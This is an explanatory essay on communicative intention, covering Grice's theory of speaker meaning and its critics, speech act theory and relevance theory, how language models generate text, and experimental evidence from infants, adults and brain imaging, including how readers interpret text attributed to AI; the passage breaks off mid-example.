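# Communicative intention in people and in language models

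## What is it to mean something by what one says?

A communicative intention is an intention to have an audience recognise that you are trying to get something across to them. Many philosophers and linguists hold that human communication depends on such intentions, and some hold that these intentions give an utterance its meaning. Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gave the idea its modern form, which people have been amending and attacking ever since. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the subject newly practical, because people act on the fluent sentences these programs produce and it is not obvious that the programs intend anything.

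Late one evening, as a guest finishes a drink, the host says "The last train has gone", hoping that the guest will stay the night. The words mean that the last train has left, whoever says them and for whatever reason. Philosophers call this sentence meaning. Speaker meaning is what a particular speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Here the host means that the train has gone and perhaps also that the guest is welcome to the spare room. His hope that the guest will stay is separate from both kinds of meaning, so he means the same thing even if the guest understands him perfectly and orders a taxi.

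Speakers routinely mean more than their sentences mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) retells an example of Grice's in which one person says that she is low on petrol and another answers that there is a station round the corner. His sentence does not entail that the station is open, but the remark would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so she concludes that he thinks it is open. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting himself by adding that he does not know whether the station is open.

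Intending is easy to confuse with intentionality, which is philosophers' term for being about something. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about whatever one intends, but so do other states of mind. A belief that the train has gone is about a train, and a fear of spiders is about spiders, yet neither is an intention. So someone could argue that a machine's words are about trains and still deny that the machine intends to tell anyone about them.

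### Grice's definition

Grice began with two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. If three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, the bus may still have empty seats, because the conductor may have made a mistake. One can also ask who meant that by ringing the bell. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell non-natural, and he wanted to explain non-natural meaning.

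One view, close to that of the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, explains meaning by habit. It holds that a sign means something if, through long conditioning, people in a certain state of mind tend to produce it and people who encounter it tend to end up in that state. Grice objected that people going to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are going to a dance, but putting on a tail coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way the bell means "the bus is full". Adding that the conditioning must come from use in communication makes the account circular. The habit view also covers only what a sign means in general, and leaves out what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. If the view were right, the question about language models would be much easier, since training can certainly give a program tendencies.

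Grice started from what a speaker intends on a single occasion. Intending to produce a belief is not enough for meaning something. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect that man, has not told the detective anything. Nor is it enough for the audience to recognize the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and wants her to know that he wants this. But because she can see the head for herself, Grice thought that Herod had openly let her know that John was dead without meaning it. He thought the same of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is.

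To find what is missing he compared a photograph with a drawing. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would have drawn his conclusion just as well if he had come across the photograph by accident. Now suppose the man draws the scene and shows Mr X the drawing. It could be a doodle, or an attempt at art. Mr X learns something about his wife only if he takes the man to be trying to inform him. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, set out the resulting definition in three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

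1. that the utterance produce a certain response in an audience,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that the recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for the response.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives flashing headlights as an example that meets all three conditions. A driver stopped at a junction at night sees an oncoming driver flash her lights. He reasons that she must want him to believe his own lights are off, and that she would hardly want this unless they were off. He comes to believe they are off because he has worked out what she intends.

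The definition includes recognition because telling someone something, unlike most ways of influencing people, works by getting them to recognize the speaker's intention. The American philosopher John Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, described two ways of getting someone to believe that one is French. One can speak French all day, dress in a French style and show enthusiasm for de Gaulle, but an audience that notices the purpose will grow suspicious. Or one can say "I am French", which works only if the audience notices the purpose.

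The audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must also give them a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and, with it, the grunter's wish that he blush. Grice thought the grunt meant nothing, because the hearer can't control blushing in the way he can, at least roughly, control believing something or leaving the room.

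The definition also implies that an effect the host hopes for is part of what he means only if he intends it to come about through the guest's recognition of that intention. If he wants the guest to learn that the train has gone and decide for himself what to do, he means only that the train has gone, even though he hopes the guest will spend the night in the spare room. If he wants the guest to recognise an invitation, and to stay partly because he sees the host wants this, the invitation is part of what the host means. Strawson uses the same principle to distinguish warning from informing. A person who warns intends the hearer to be on guard and to recognise that intention.

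A speaker can meet Grice's definition without rehearsing a plan. Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and held that people judge what a speaker intends much as they judge what anyone intends, by presuming the usual and looking at the context. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Grice's 1957 article did not try to solve the puzzles about intending itself, so people can accept his definition and still disagree completely about what sorts of things can have intentions.

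The first clause doesn't fit some ordinary talk. A pupil who tells the examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 means it, though he knows the examiner already believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* recounts that Grice later changed the intended effect, so that the hearer is to think, and have actively in mind, that the speaker believes what he says. This change accommodates the pupil's case but makes the definition more complicated.

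### Hidden intentions

Strawson raised a deeper objection. He accepted the three clauses but described someone who satisfies them without communicating. A man wants someone to believe something, so he plants convincing-looking evidence for it where that person will find it. The other person is watching. The planter knows this, but the watcher does not know that he knows. The watcher can see that the evidence is planted, but he will reason that the planter wants him to believe this thing and would not want that unless it were true, and so he will come to believe it. The planter intends all of this. Yet he has not told the watcher anything, or even tried to, since the watcher thinks he is working in secret. Strawson concluded that a speaker needs a fourth intention, which is for the audience to recognise that he intends them to recognise what he is trying to achieve.

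Strawson suspected that an ingenious counterexample would defeat this addition too, and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer provided one in a 1972 book. In a version of his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice is at the piano when Bob walks in, and she sings "Moon Over Miami" as raucously as she can to get rid of him. She intends Bob to realise that she wants him gone and to leave for that reason, but also to believe that she was relying only on the noise to drive him out. Strawson's fourth intention rules this case out. But if a friend helps by sending Bob a misleading text message, Alice can have the fourth intention and hide that intention from him. A similar counterexample can be constructed for each new clause, so the definition may always need another.

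Grice considered adding no more intentions to his definition once they became too complicated for anyone to have. He was not satisfied with this, since nobody could say where that point lay. He preferred to ban hidden intentions outright, so that a speaker means something only if no part of his plan depends on hiding an intention of this sort from the audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two complaints, that the ban is ad hoc and that it is odd to exclude such elaborate deceptions when the definition lets in ordinary lies. A fair answer to the second is that a liar openly tries to get the hearer to believe something, though he conceals that he does not believe it himself.

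Schiffer's own repair was to require mutual knowledge. Two people who face each other across a table with a candle on it both know that the candle is there, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on. Schiffer held that a speaker must intend to make it mutual knowledge that he is trying to affect the audience in the way Grice described. The watcher and the planter never have this mutual knowledge. Critics objected that no finite mind can hold infinitely many pieces of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection a mistake, which seems right, because the people at the table only need to be able to work out the next level if it ever mattered.

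The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson wanted an account closer to what minds do. In their relevance theory, a fact is manifest to people who are able to represent it and accept it as true, even if they haven't yet done so. People therefore don't have to know the fact already, but they must be able to notice or infer it. Sperber and Wilson also divided Grice's set of intentions in two. An informative intention is, put simply, the intention to inform an audience of something. A communicative intention is the intention that the audience recognise that informative intention. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, illustrate the difference with a guest who might like another drink. If she leaves her empty glass where the host will see it, intending him to conclude this, she has only an informative intention. If she catches his eye and waves the glass, she has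 a communicative intention as well.

The informative and communicative intentions can also succeed separately. The audience has understood once it recognises the informative intention, but Wilson and Sperber say that whether it then believes what it hears depends on how far it trusts the communicator. Many other writers use "communicative intention" for Grice's whole set of intentions, but the narrower sense distinguishes understanding a speaker from believing one.

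Sperber and Wilson gave up Grice's third clause, and in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015) they argue that there is no sharp line between showing and telling for it to mark. For example, a man invited to play squash might respond by displaying his bandaged leg. The bandage is some evidence that he cannot play, and his displaying it in reply is further evidence. If the leg were in a plaster cast, the cast would be nearly enough evidence by itself. Even Herod's case changes if Salome has never seen John, because the head then shows her that somebody is dead, but she depends on Herod's intention to learn who. A plain statement is at the telling end of the scale, where all the evidence comes from the speaker's open intention to be believed. That evidence is good only if the speaker is competent and honest. A chatbot's answer to a factual question has the outward form of a plain statement.

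Sperber and Wilson's account covers more than Grice's. *Relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) describes Mary opening a window at the seaside and sniffing appreciatively so that Peter will do the same. She is plainly communicating, though no sentence would capture what she communicates. On every account, communication is done openly and seems to require some ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, which psychologists call theory of mind. There is disagreement about how much of this ability is needed, and some philosophers have developed less demanding accounts with infants and animals in mind.

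### The captured soldier

Searle thought that Grice had neglected the meaning of the words themselves. In his example, Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants to tell them that he is a German officer, but he knows no Italian and only one line of German, from a poem he learned at school: "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" He recites it, trusting that they know too little German to see through him. He intends them to believe that he is a German officer because they recognise that he is trying to tell them so. These intentions seem to satisfy Grice's account, but the soldier does not mean "I am a German officer" by a sentence that asks whether one knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. Searle concluded that what one can mean depends partly on convention. A speaker who uses words literally intends the audience to recognise the effect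 he is aiming for through the rules that connect those words with that effect.

Grice denied that the soldier's case, carefully described, was a counterexample. The Open University suggests that he could have made a smaller concession, requiring only that the speaker's intention fit what the speaker thinks the sentence means in the community. The soldier fails this test because he knows that his line does not mean that he is an officer, and meaning still depends only on what is in the speaker's head. A looser version would require the intention to fit only what the speaker thinks the audience takes the sentence to mean. This looks less helpful, since the soldier hopes the Italians will take his line to mean that he is an officer.

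Both sides agree that hearers usually rely on conventions to find out what a speaker intends. They disagree about whether conventions also help make it true that the speaker means it. Whether sentence meaning itself rests on speakers' intentions, as Grice tentatively proposed in 1957, is a separate dispute. The soldier has the intention but lacks the right words, while a program that produces correct German on request may have the right words but lack the intention.

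### What one does in saying something

People use sentences to do things as well as to mean things. Another Oxford philosopher, J. L. Austin, divided an utterance into three acts in *How To Do Things with Words*, lectures published in 1962. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what one does in saying them, such as warning, ordering, promising or asking, and is what "speech act" now usually means. The perlocutionary act is what one brings about by saying them. When a man says "Shoot her!", in saying it he urges or orders someone to shoot, and by saying it he may persuade him to. The host's remark divides the same way, into saying that the train has gone, inviting the guest to stay, and getting him to stay. Austin offered a rough test for telling the last two acts apart. One can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but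 not "I convince you that", because convincing depends on what happens to the hearer.

Within the locutionary layer, Austin distinguishes making a noise, uttering words, and using words with a sense and reference. In his view, a monkey that makes a noise just like "go" has not uttered a word, because it does not produce the noise as part of a vocabulary and grammar. A person who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it has uttered words but has not used them with a sense and reference.

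Austin also held that a warning succeeds only if the audience takes it as a warning, a condition he called securing uptake. Strawson used Grice to explain this: to take an utterance as a warning is to recognise the open intention behind it. But he thought this explanation applied only to some speech acts. When an umpire gives a batsman out or a jury returns a verdict, the act depends on the right person saying the right words within an established procedure. A bridge player who says "redouble" without meaning to may still have redoubled, though Strawson regarded this as a deviant case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers in Grice's tradition usually class assertion, the speech act of putting a claim forward as true and being answerable for it, with the acts that need a communicative intention. Promising has features of both kinds, because Austin counted the speaker's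 commitment as part of the act itself and not as one of its effects.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. At each position in the text, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again for the next token. The network receives the user's words and the model's own earlier words as one sequence, with markers to show whose turn is whose.

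A network with only this training continues whatever text it receives, in the manner of that text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers adjust the same values again, using examples of good replies, ratings of replies by people or other models, and rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. Training then depends on how well a reply serves some purpose, and no longer only on how well it matches what somebody once wrote. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model works as an agent, surrounding software carries out some of what it writes, for instance by running a search or sending an email, then adds the result to the sequence and lets the model continue, sometimes for hours. An agent asked to book a room may email a hotel, and the clerk will read the email as a request.

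## What evidence shows that human communication depends on intentions?

Grice and his critics argued mostly from imagined cases, such as the captured soldier. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since looked for communicative intentions in infants, in adults playing unusual games and in people in brain scanners. Their results are easy to overinterpret. Some bear on whether speakers form communicative intentions, but many more bear on whether hearers attribute such intentions to speakers, and hearers could be mistaken. Others show only that people keep track of what a partner can see or knows, which people can do without communicating, as a tennis player does with her opponent.

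### Infants

Infants communicate before they can talk, so a shared language can't explain how they do it. They usually start pointing between 9 and 12 months. Rohlfing, Grimminger and Lüke (2017), in *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*, list four motives for pointing: requesting something, asking for information, sharing an attitude, and giving somebody information they need. The last matters most for Grice's theory, because a child who informs an adult seems to want to change what the adult knows.

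The psychologist Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues found that 12-month-olds pointed more to an object an adult was looking for if the adult had not seen it fall or seen anyone hide it, as Rohlfing and colleagues report. Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner’s Attentional and Knowledge States*, argued that infants in such experiments may simply be reacting to how the adult behaves while searching. She may frown, raise her hands or ask "Where has it gone?"

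Meng and Hashiya studied infants' pointing when the adult was not searching for anything. Sixteen infants aged 13 to 18 months each played with one toy with an experimenter, and with a similar toy with their mother while the experimenter was out of the booth. The experimenter then sat facing the infant, and both toys appeared in windows behind her. She chatted but asked no questions. On trials where infants pointed, they pointed first to the toy that was new to her 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another sixteen infants did the same, but the experimenter who sat facing them at the end was a different one, who had played with neither toy. These infants pointed first to the toy they had played with with their mother 51% of the time.

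The infants were probably not asking for the toy. If they had been, we would expect them to keep pointing or reach for it, but infants in the first group pointed again on only 4 of 64 trials and reached on 8. Meng and Hashiya acknowledge that infants may have wanted to share their interest in the toy with the experimenter, or to see her look surprised or pleased. The control group's 95% confidence interval also ran from 34% to 67%, so those infants could have had the same preference as the first group. The experiment is fair evidence that infants track what a partner has experienced, but weaker evidence that they want to inform her.

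Even if infants do want to inform the adult, this is only an informative intention in Sperber and Wilson's terms, like that of a guest who leaves her empty glass where the host will notice it. An infant with a communicative intention should also care whether the adult has understood. Grosse and colleagues reported in 2010 that toddlers will correct an adult who has misunderstood their request even when they have already got the object they wanted. This supports the theory better than helpful pointing does, since a child who cared only about the object would have no reason to correct the adult. Rohlfing and colleagues report a related sign in everyday pointing, which is that from about 18 months children begin to make sure the other person is looking at them before they point.

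Rohlfing and colleagues think early communication need not start from the infant's intentions. Three-month-olds adjust their posture when an adult comes to pick them up, and adults treat the movement as a contribution to a shared activity. Over many exchanges, adults respond to some movements and ignore others. For example, they answer a 10-month-old who points at a picture with her finger but not one who points with her nose. In this way, the child gains control over a gesture that was not deliberate at first. If this is right, communication can begin when only one party has the intentions Grice described, provided that party is willing to make up for what the other lacks.

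Toddlers at home rarely try to give information, the behavior these experiments look for. Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, studied an hour of home video for each of 47 children aged 13, 18 or 23 months, mostly from well-educated families in New York. They counted 2,817 occasions when a child started an exchange by pointing, reaching, giving something or holding it out. In about half of these, the child was sharing interest or emotion, or trying to get or keep attention. Requests made up 40%, and attempts to get information or help made up 8.3%. Only 1.7% were attempts to give information, as when a child points to their finger and says "hurt".

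Eighteen of the 47 children volunteered information at least once in the hour. The number rises to 40 if we include children who answered a question that a parent really needed answered, such as where an object was. Older children gave somewhat more information, but the sample was too small to measure this well.

The study can't establish that the children had these intentions, because the coders inferred them from the context. A second coder agreed on 85% of the cases, but both could have been wrong about what a child intended. The coders also classed any unclear case as sharing, which inflates that category. The study does show that toddlers spend very little of their time telling people things, which is philosophers' favourite example of communication.

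Infants also form expectations about what speech does between other people. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* (Cheung, Xiao and Lai, 2012) reports an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched two women sitting behind a toy lion and a toy pig. Depending on the group, the first woman spoke in Japanese, read the same words aloud from a book, clapped her hands, or sat in silence. The infants came from Cantonese-speaking families and presumably understood none of the Japanese. The second woman then grasped one of the toys. After three rounds, the first woman appeared alone and grasped either the same toy or the other one.

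Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. The table gives the average time for which they looked.

| What the first woman had done | She takes the other toy | She takes the same toy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 29.0 s | 17.8 s |
| Clapped | 24.0 s | 15.9 s |
| Read aloud | 19.8 s | 19.2 s |
| Sat in silence | 19.6 s | 20.2 s |

The infants seem to have expected the first woman to want the toy her companion had taken, but only if she had spoken or clapped beforehand. Cheung and colleagues conclude that infants understood speaking and clapping as ways to convey an intention, and that they discounted reading from the book because the book explained it. Infants might instead expect people who communicate to have similar goals, whatever they communicate. Cheung and colleagues thought this unlikely because the second woman reached for the toy immediately after the speech or clapping.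 The timing makes their interpretation more natural but does not rule out the other.

The experiment used data from 70 infants, after the team had excluded 47 others, mostly because they cried or fussed or because the two observers disagreed too often about where they were looking. It tested what infants attribute to other people, so it provides no evidence about their own intentions when they communicate. The infants attributed to the woman a wish for a particular toy, but their looking times can be explained without assuming they thought she also wanted her companion to recognise this wish.

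### Adults without a shared code

When two adults talk, they rely so heavily on language that it is hard to see what their intentions add. Some researchers therefore study communication without language. In 2009, Thomas Scott-Phillips and colleagues described a game in which players can communicate only by moving, so they must first make clear that a movement is a signal. In another game, called the tacit communication game, one player has to show the other a target location on a grid by moving a geometrical shape around the grid.

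In such games, a player who sees her partner make a strange detour must first realise that the detour is for her benefit, and then work out what her partner means by it. In ordinary conversation the first step is trivial, because people seldom produce sentences for any other reason. Players who succeed in the early rounds can't be relying on a convention, since they have not yet had time to develop one. Stevenson's appeal to long conditioning therefore does little to explain this early success. It better explains the later rounds, when a pair may have settled into a private code.

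Pointing allows a more exact comparison, because people can make nearly the same movement with and without a communicative purpose. In *Communicative knowledge pervasively influences sensorimotor computations*, Murillo Oosterwijk, de Boer and colleagues (2017) asked thirteen groups of three people to open an imaginary vault. The communicator could see the code but not enter it, while the addressee, who sat on one side of her, could enter it but not see it. The third player watched from the other side. The communicator pointed to one of three coloured tokens to indicate the code. On some trials, a computer registered where she pointed and displayed the answer on the addressee's screen, so pointing worked like pressing a button. On the others, a wire was supposedly broken, and the addressee had to watch her finger to learn the code.

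Communicators held their finger still near the token for 426 milliseconds on average when the addressee had to read the gesture, and for 225 when the computer did. When the addressee had to read the gesture, they also took about a tenth of a second longer to start moving, and they aimed slightly further outward when pointing to the left or right token, which made it easier to tell from the middle one. The end point also shifted very slightly towards the addressee's side. Moving the addressee from left to right changed the end point by 1.7 millimetres when the gesture had to inform him and by 0.5 when it did not.

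On every trial the communicator wanted the addressee to have the code, so a general wish to be helpful can't explain the difference. She moved differently because she expected a person to interpret the movement. This is some of the better evidence about speakers, since it shows people planning an action around how somebody will understand it. But it doesn't meet Grice's full definition, because a person who merely wanted her finger to be easy to see might also hold it still for longer, without trying to get the addressee to recognise her intention.

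### Brain scans

When people think about what somebody else believes or wants, the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) and the temporo-parietal junction (above and behind the ear) usually become more active. If a speaker has to consider the audience's thoughts to communicate, these areas should be more active when she plans a message than when she plans the same words or movements for no one.

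*Theory of Mind and the brain substrates* (Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller, 2025) reviews several comparisons of this kind, with mixed results. Speaking into a microphone to another person activated lower parts of the prefrontal cortex more than testing the microphone did. In a game like Taboo, where a player describes a word without saying it, activity in the left temporo-parietal junction and parts of the frontal and temporal lobes differed depending on whether the partner already knew the word. The grid game involved another area, at the back of the right superior temporal sulcus, and further work indicated that this area makes a causal contribution. All of these areas have some connection with thinking about other people, but the variation between tasks is evidence against a single "communicative intention" area.

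Schippers, Gazzola and colleagues (2009), in *Playing Charades in the fMRI*, scanned twelve couples playing charades and found none of the expected frontal activity. One partner lay in the scanner and acted out words such as "nutcracker" or "ride a bike" for 90 seconds each, knowing that the other would have to guess them from a recording. The partners then swapped places. They guessed 86% of the words correctly and described the game as a genuine form of communication. The analysis covered twenty people because four had moved their heads too much.

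Schippers and colleagues found that the medial prefrontal cortex was no more active than at rest, whether people were gesturing or guessing. When they looked specifically at the temporo-parietal junction, they found activity while people watched the gestures but not while they made them. This region was active even when people watched on another day and had been told not to guess.

These players plainly intended to get something across, so either intending to communicate does not require the medial prefrontal cortex or the scanner did not detect its contribution. Schippers and colleagues point out that people at rest tend to think about themselves, which also activates this area. Gesturing would stop such thoughts, and the resulting drop in activity could hide a smaller increase from thinking about the partner. They also suggest that the area may respond more to gestures about inner states,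 such as feeling cold, than to gestures about nutcrackers. Scans show which areas are active, but researchers have to infer what those areas are doing from other experiments.

Vanlangendonck, Willems and Hagoort (2018), in *Taking common ground into account*, used a better comparison. They analysed twenty pairs in which a speaker in the scanner described objects on a grid to a listener outside it. In other rounds there was no listener, and the speaker described the objects for herself. Only the speaker could see some of the objects. She might see three glasses and have to describe the middle-sized one while the smallest was hidden from the listener. For the listener to identify it, she had to call it the small glass, although it was the medium one of the three she could see.

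Speakers took the listener's view on about 70% of such trials. When nobody was listening, they described the object from their own point of view about 75% of the time. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when the speaker had to allow for what the listener couldn't see than in rounds without a listener or in trials where no relevant object was hidden. When the team averaged over all trial types, however, planning for a listener added activity in only one cluster in the right frontal lobe, which is not a core part of the network for thinking about other minds.

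Together with the charades result, this suggests that the medial prefrontal cortex has more to do with handling a difference in perspective than with intending to communicate. The charades result doesn't fit this perfectly, because a charades partner also lacks something the gesturer knows, namely the word. But Vanlangendonck and colleagues' finding is mainly about partners tracking each other. Speakers communicated on the easy trials too, and there was little sign of this in the area's activity.

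Other researchers have scanned the recipient. Möttönen, Farmer and Watkins (2016), in *Neural basis of understanding communicative actions*, showed films of hand movements to sixteen people who knew no sign language and asked them to spot repeated movements. The team then told them that the movements were signs from British Sign Language, taught them what half of the signs meant, and scanned them again. The inferior frontal gyrus, an area on each side of the brain that includes part of the classical language network, responded to the movements only in the second scan, and it responded even to signs whose meanings people had not learned.

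The activity in this area may come from trying to guess what the signs meant rather than from recognising an intention to communicate. Thirteen of the sixteen people said afterwards that they had tried to guess the meaning of some of the unfamiliar signs. Four people had also suspected from the start that some of the movements were signs, and their activity changed in much the same way as everyone else's. That would be surprising if the change depended on coming to believe that somebody was communicating. Still, people process a movement differently once they take it to be a signal, even if they don't know what it means.

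Hearers distinguish between speech acts quickly. Tomasello and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single word, such as "flower", was used either to name an object or to request it. Brain activity differed within a tenth of a second, and requests engaged both the right temporo-parietal junction and areas that control movement. The hearer may be registering what the speaker wants, and may also be preparing to hand something over, which is how Tomasello and colleagues explain the activity in the movement areas.

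### Who do readers think wrote it?

If readers look for a writer's intention, they should read a sentence differently when they believe nobody intended anything by it. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs and two colleagues tested this with comparisons such as "A family album is like a museum". They told some readers that famous twentieth-century poets had written the comparisons, and others that a computer program had assembled them at random from a list of words.

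Readers rated the comparisons as more meaningful when they thought that poets had written them. They were also quicker to decide that a metaphor made sense and slower to dismiss nonsense, such as "A tortoise shell is like an art gallery", apparently because people search for longer before giving up if they think there is something to find. Other readers, who wrote down what the comparisons meant, found more meanings in them when they thought the writers were poets.

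In a later replication, researchers tested whether readers decided quickly because the supposed author made the sentences easier to make sense of, or because expecting poetry made them readier to press the "meaningful" button before reading a word. They used a diffusion model, a mathematical model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. A reader with a prior bias starts closer to one threshold, whereas a reader who finds the sentence easier to make sense of builds up evidence faster. The supposed author affected the speed of the build-up and not the starting point, which is consistent with Gibbs's interpretation.

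Even so, famous poets and a random program differ in more than intentions, since readers also expect the poets to write well. Gibbs held that readers think about the author early in understanding a text. In a review of Gibbs's book *Intentions in the Experience of Meaning*, David Miall (2003) replies that a faster judgement does not show what happens in the first moments of reading, and that nobody had yet established whether readers infer an author's intentions automatically or only when it suits their purposes. Gibbs also discusses a reader who finds "Whales eat plankton" on an anonymous scrap of paper and apparently understands it without wondering what anyone intended. Miall thinks even this sentence gives some sign of an author, because whoever wrote it assumed that the reader knows what whales are.

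People also attribute intentions freely. Miall mentions a film of dots moving at random, in which almost every viewer saw some dots "chasing" or "following" others. An experiment on attribution can therefore show how an audience interprets what it sees or reads, but not whether there was an intention behind it.

Language models have given researchers a more natural comparison than a program that picks words at random. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, studied irony because an ironic remark is false on its face and the reader has to decide whether the speaker intended that. Native Mandarin speakers read short exchanges. In one, somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, the person has eaten salad. Thirty participants believed the replies came from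 a person, and the other twenty-nine believed they came from an AI companion. Both groups read the same replies, which the experimenters had prepared in advance.

Participants could explain a mismatched reply as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness, or something else. They were less likely to choose irony when they attributed the reply to the AI. Irony normally changes the brain's electrical response, measured at the scalp, about 200 milliseconds after the crucial word, when readers begin to detect the mismatch. It does so again from about 500 milliseconds, when readers are thought to give up the literal reading and look for what the speaker meant. Both changes were weaker when participants attributed the reply to the AI, and both varied with how sincere and trustworthy a participant considered AI to be.

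Rao and colleagues conclude that people only partly treat an AI as having intentions. But the participants may have thought an AI more likely to make a mistake. Someone who calls a reply a misunderstanding still treats it as an attempt to answer, so readers can see less irony in a reply and still see some intention behind it.

Rao and colleagues describe an earlier result that is also hard to reconcile with this evidence. People rated irony from an AI system that predated language models as no less ironic or intentional than irony from a person. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of applying the rules of human conversation to machines without thinking, or of treating the machine as an extension of its programmer. If that is right, high ratings of intention are poor evidence that people have really attributed an intention.

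Some effects of labelling text as a model's or a person's have little to do with intentions. In *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM*, Rao and colleagues report that readers' brains reacted less to nonsensical content, and more to grammatical mistakes, when readers attributed the text to a language model rather than a person. Readers seem to expect models to get facts wrong and grammar right. People can learn which errors a partner tends to make, as they might learn that a colleague is bad with dates, and they could do so equally well if the partner had no intentions.

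*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* measured readers' empathy for personal stories. When readers were not told who had written a story, average empathy was 4.01 for stories by people and 3.83 for stories from a collection written by ChatGPT. When they were told, the averages were 4.10 and 3.61, so the gap more than doubled. Stories that ChatGPT newly wrote based on the reader's own story scored higher than human ones when the author was hidden, 4.30 against 3.96, but this lead disappeared once readers knew who had written them. Readers may care less about a machine's story because nobody is trying to tell them anything, or because the events in it never happened to anyone, and the ratings do not separate these reasons.

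## Do people ever speak without a communicative intention?

People swear at printers and rehearse speeches in empty rooms, and they may not be trying to communicate anything to anyone when they do. Even if people often speak this way, that is weak evidence against the view that communicative intention separates human speakers from language models. Someone who mutters to himself can still ask another person for the salt, and his muttering shows little about what asking requires. To show that people resemble language models in this respect, the evidence would have to show that people lack communicative intentions even when they tell, ask or warn each other.

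### Talking to nobody

Defenders of Grice usually explain solitary speech case by case. They say that a diarist is writing to her future self, a driver who curses his car is being briefly irrational, and someone practising a speech is only pretending to mean it. In *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, the philosopher Daniel Harris accepts some of these replies but admits they can seem ad hoc. The replies also do not explain why language helps people remember a phone number or sort out their thoughts.

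Brian Loar, who had once defended Grice's programme, came to think that it faced a more basic problem. People may think partly in a language, in which case their intentions could depend on language as much as language depends on intentions. Galen Strawson, the son of the Strawson who objected to Grice's definition, goes further. His *Language without communication intention* (2018) argues that a language could flourish in a community where nobody had communicative intentions, provided its members had certain other attitudes to what words mean.

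Harris replies by separating how language is built from what people use it for. He thinks Grice's followers should explain the mental machinery that lets people communicate instead of trying to define "meaning". On his account, a planning system selects an effect to produce in somebody's mind and sends an instruction to a language system, which turns it into words. The hearer's language system recovers part of what the speaker intended, and the hearer infers the rest. The language system can also take instructions that serve plans other than communicating. When a woman rehearses a speech, her language system receives much the same instruction as it will on the day, but as part of a plan to pretend she is addressing an audience.

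This account can explain inner speech if we add only that the language system's output can return to it as input before reaching the mouth. There is good evidence for such a loop in short-term memory. People find it harder to remember a list of words that sound alike, and harder to remember any list while repeating an irrelevant syllable aloud. Harris suggests, more speculatively, that the loop also explains how talking helps people think. The language system has to produce definite words even when the instruction it receives is vague, so a speaker may get back something more precise than she put in, and may decide she prefers it.

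This seems a good answer to the examples of the printer and the empty room. It does not settle Loar's deeper worry, since it does not show that people could form complicated intentions without a language. It also has a drawback, because if the same system produces sentences for many purposes, a well-formed sentence is weak evidence that a communicative intention produced it.

### Slips, stock phrases and hurried speakers

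Slips of the tongue are poor examples of speech without intention, because a word is a slip only if the speaker was trying to say something else. Pavese and Radulescu, in *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, discuss someone who says "I jeopardize you to handle my duties" when he wants to deputise a colleague. He has a communicative intention but uses the wrong verb. Speakers often correct a slip at once. According to one explanation, described in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, several words compete when a speaker chooses one, and the right word stays active after the wrong one has come out, so she can produce it immediately.

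Stock phrases are better examples of speech without a communicative intention. When a diner answers a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too", he probably means to return a courtesy, but he does not intend the waiter to recognise a wish about the waiter's own dinner. Some people also say "thank you" to cash machines. The habit theory of meaning, which Grice rejected, fits these phrases better than it fits most talk.

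Pavese and Radulescu describe a more unusual case, in which a speaker plans carefully but lacks the intention that Grice's definition requires. A thief in a monastery needs directions to an underground passage. In the dark, he can't tell whether the person approaching him is a priest or an ordinary citizen, and the two groups speak different languages. He knows a string of sounds that means "Where is the access to the library?" in the priests' language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in the citizens' language. Either answer will get him to the passage, so he makes the sounds. If the person is a priest, the thief has asked about the library, but he didn't intend to ask that question in particular. He also doesn't want the person to recognise his actual plan.

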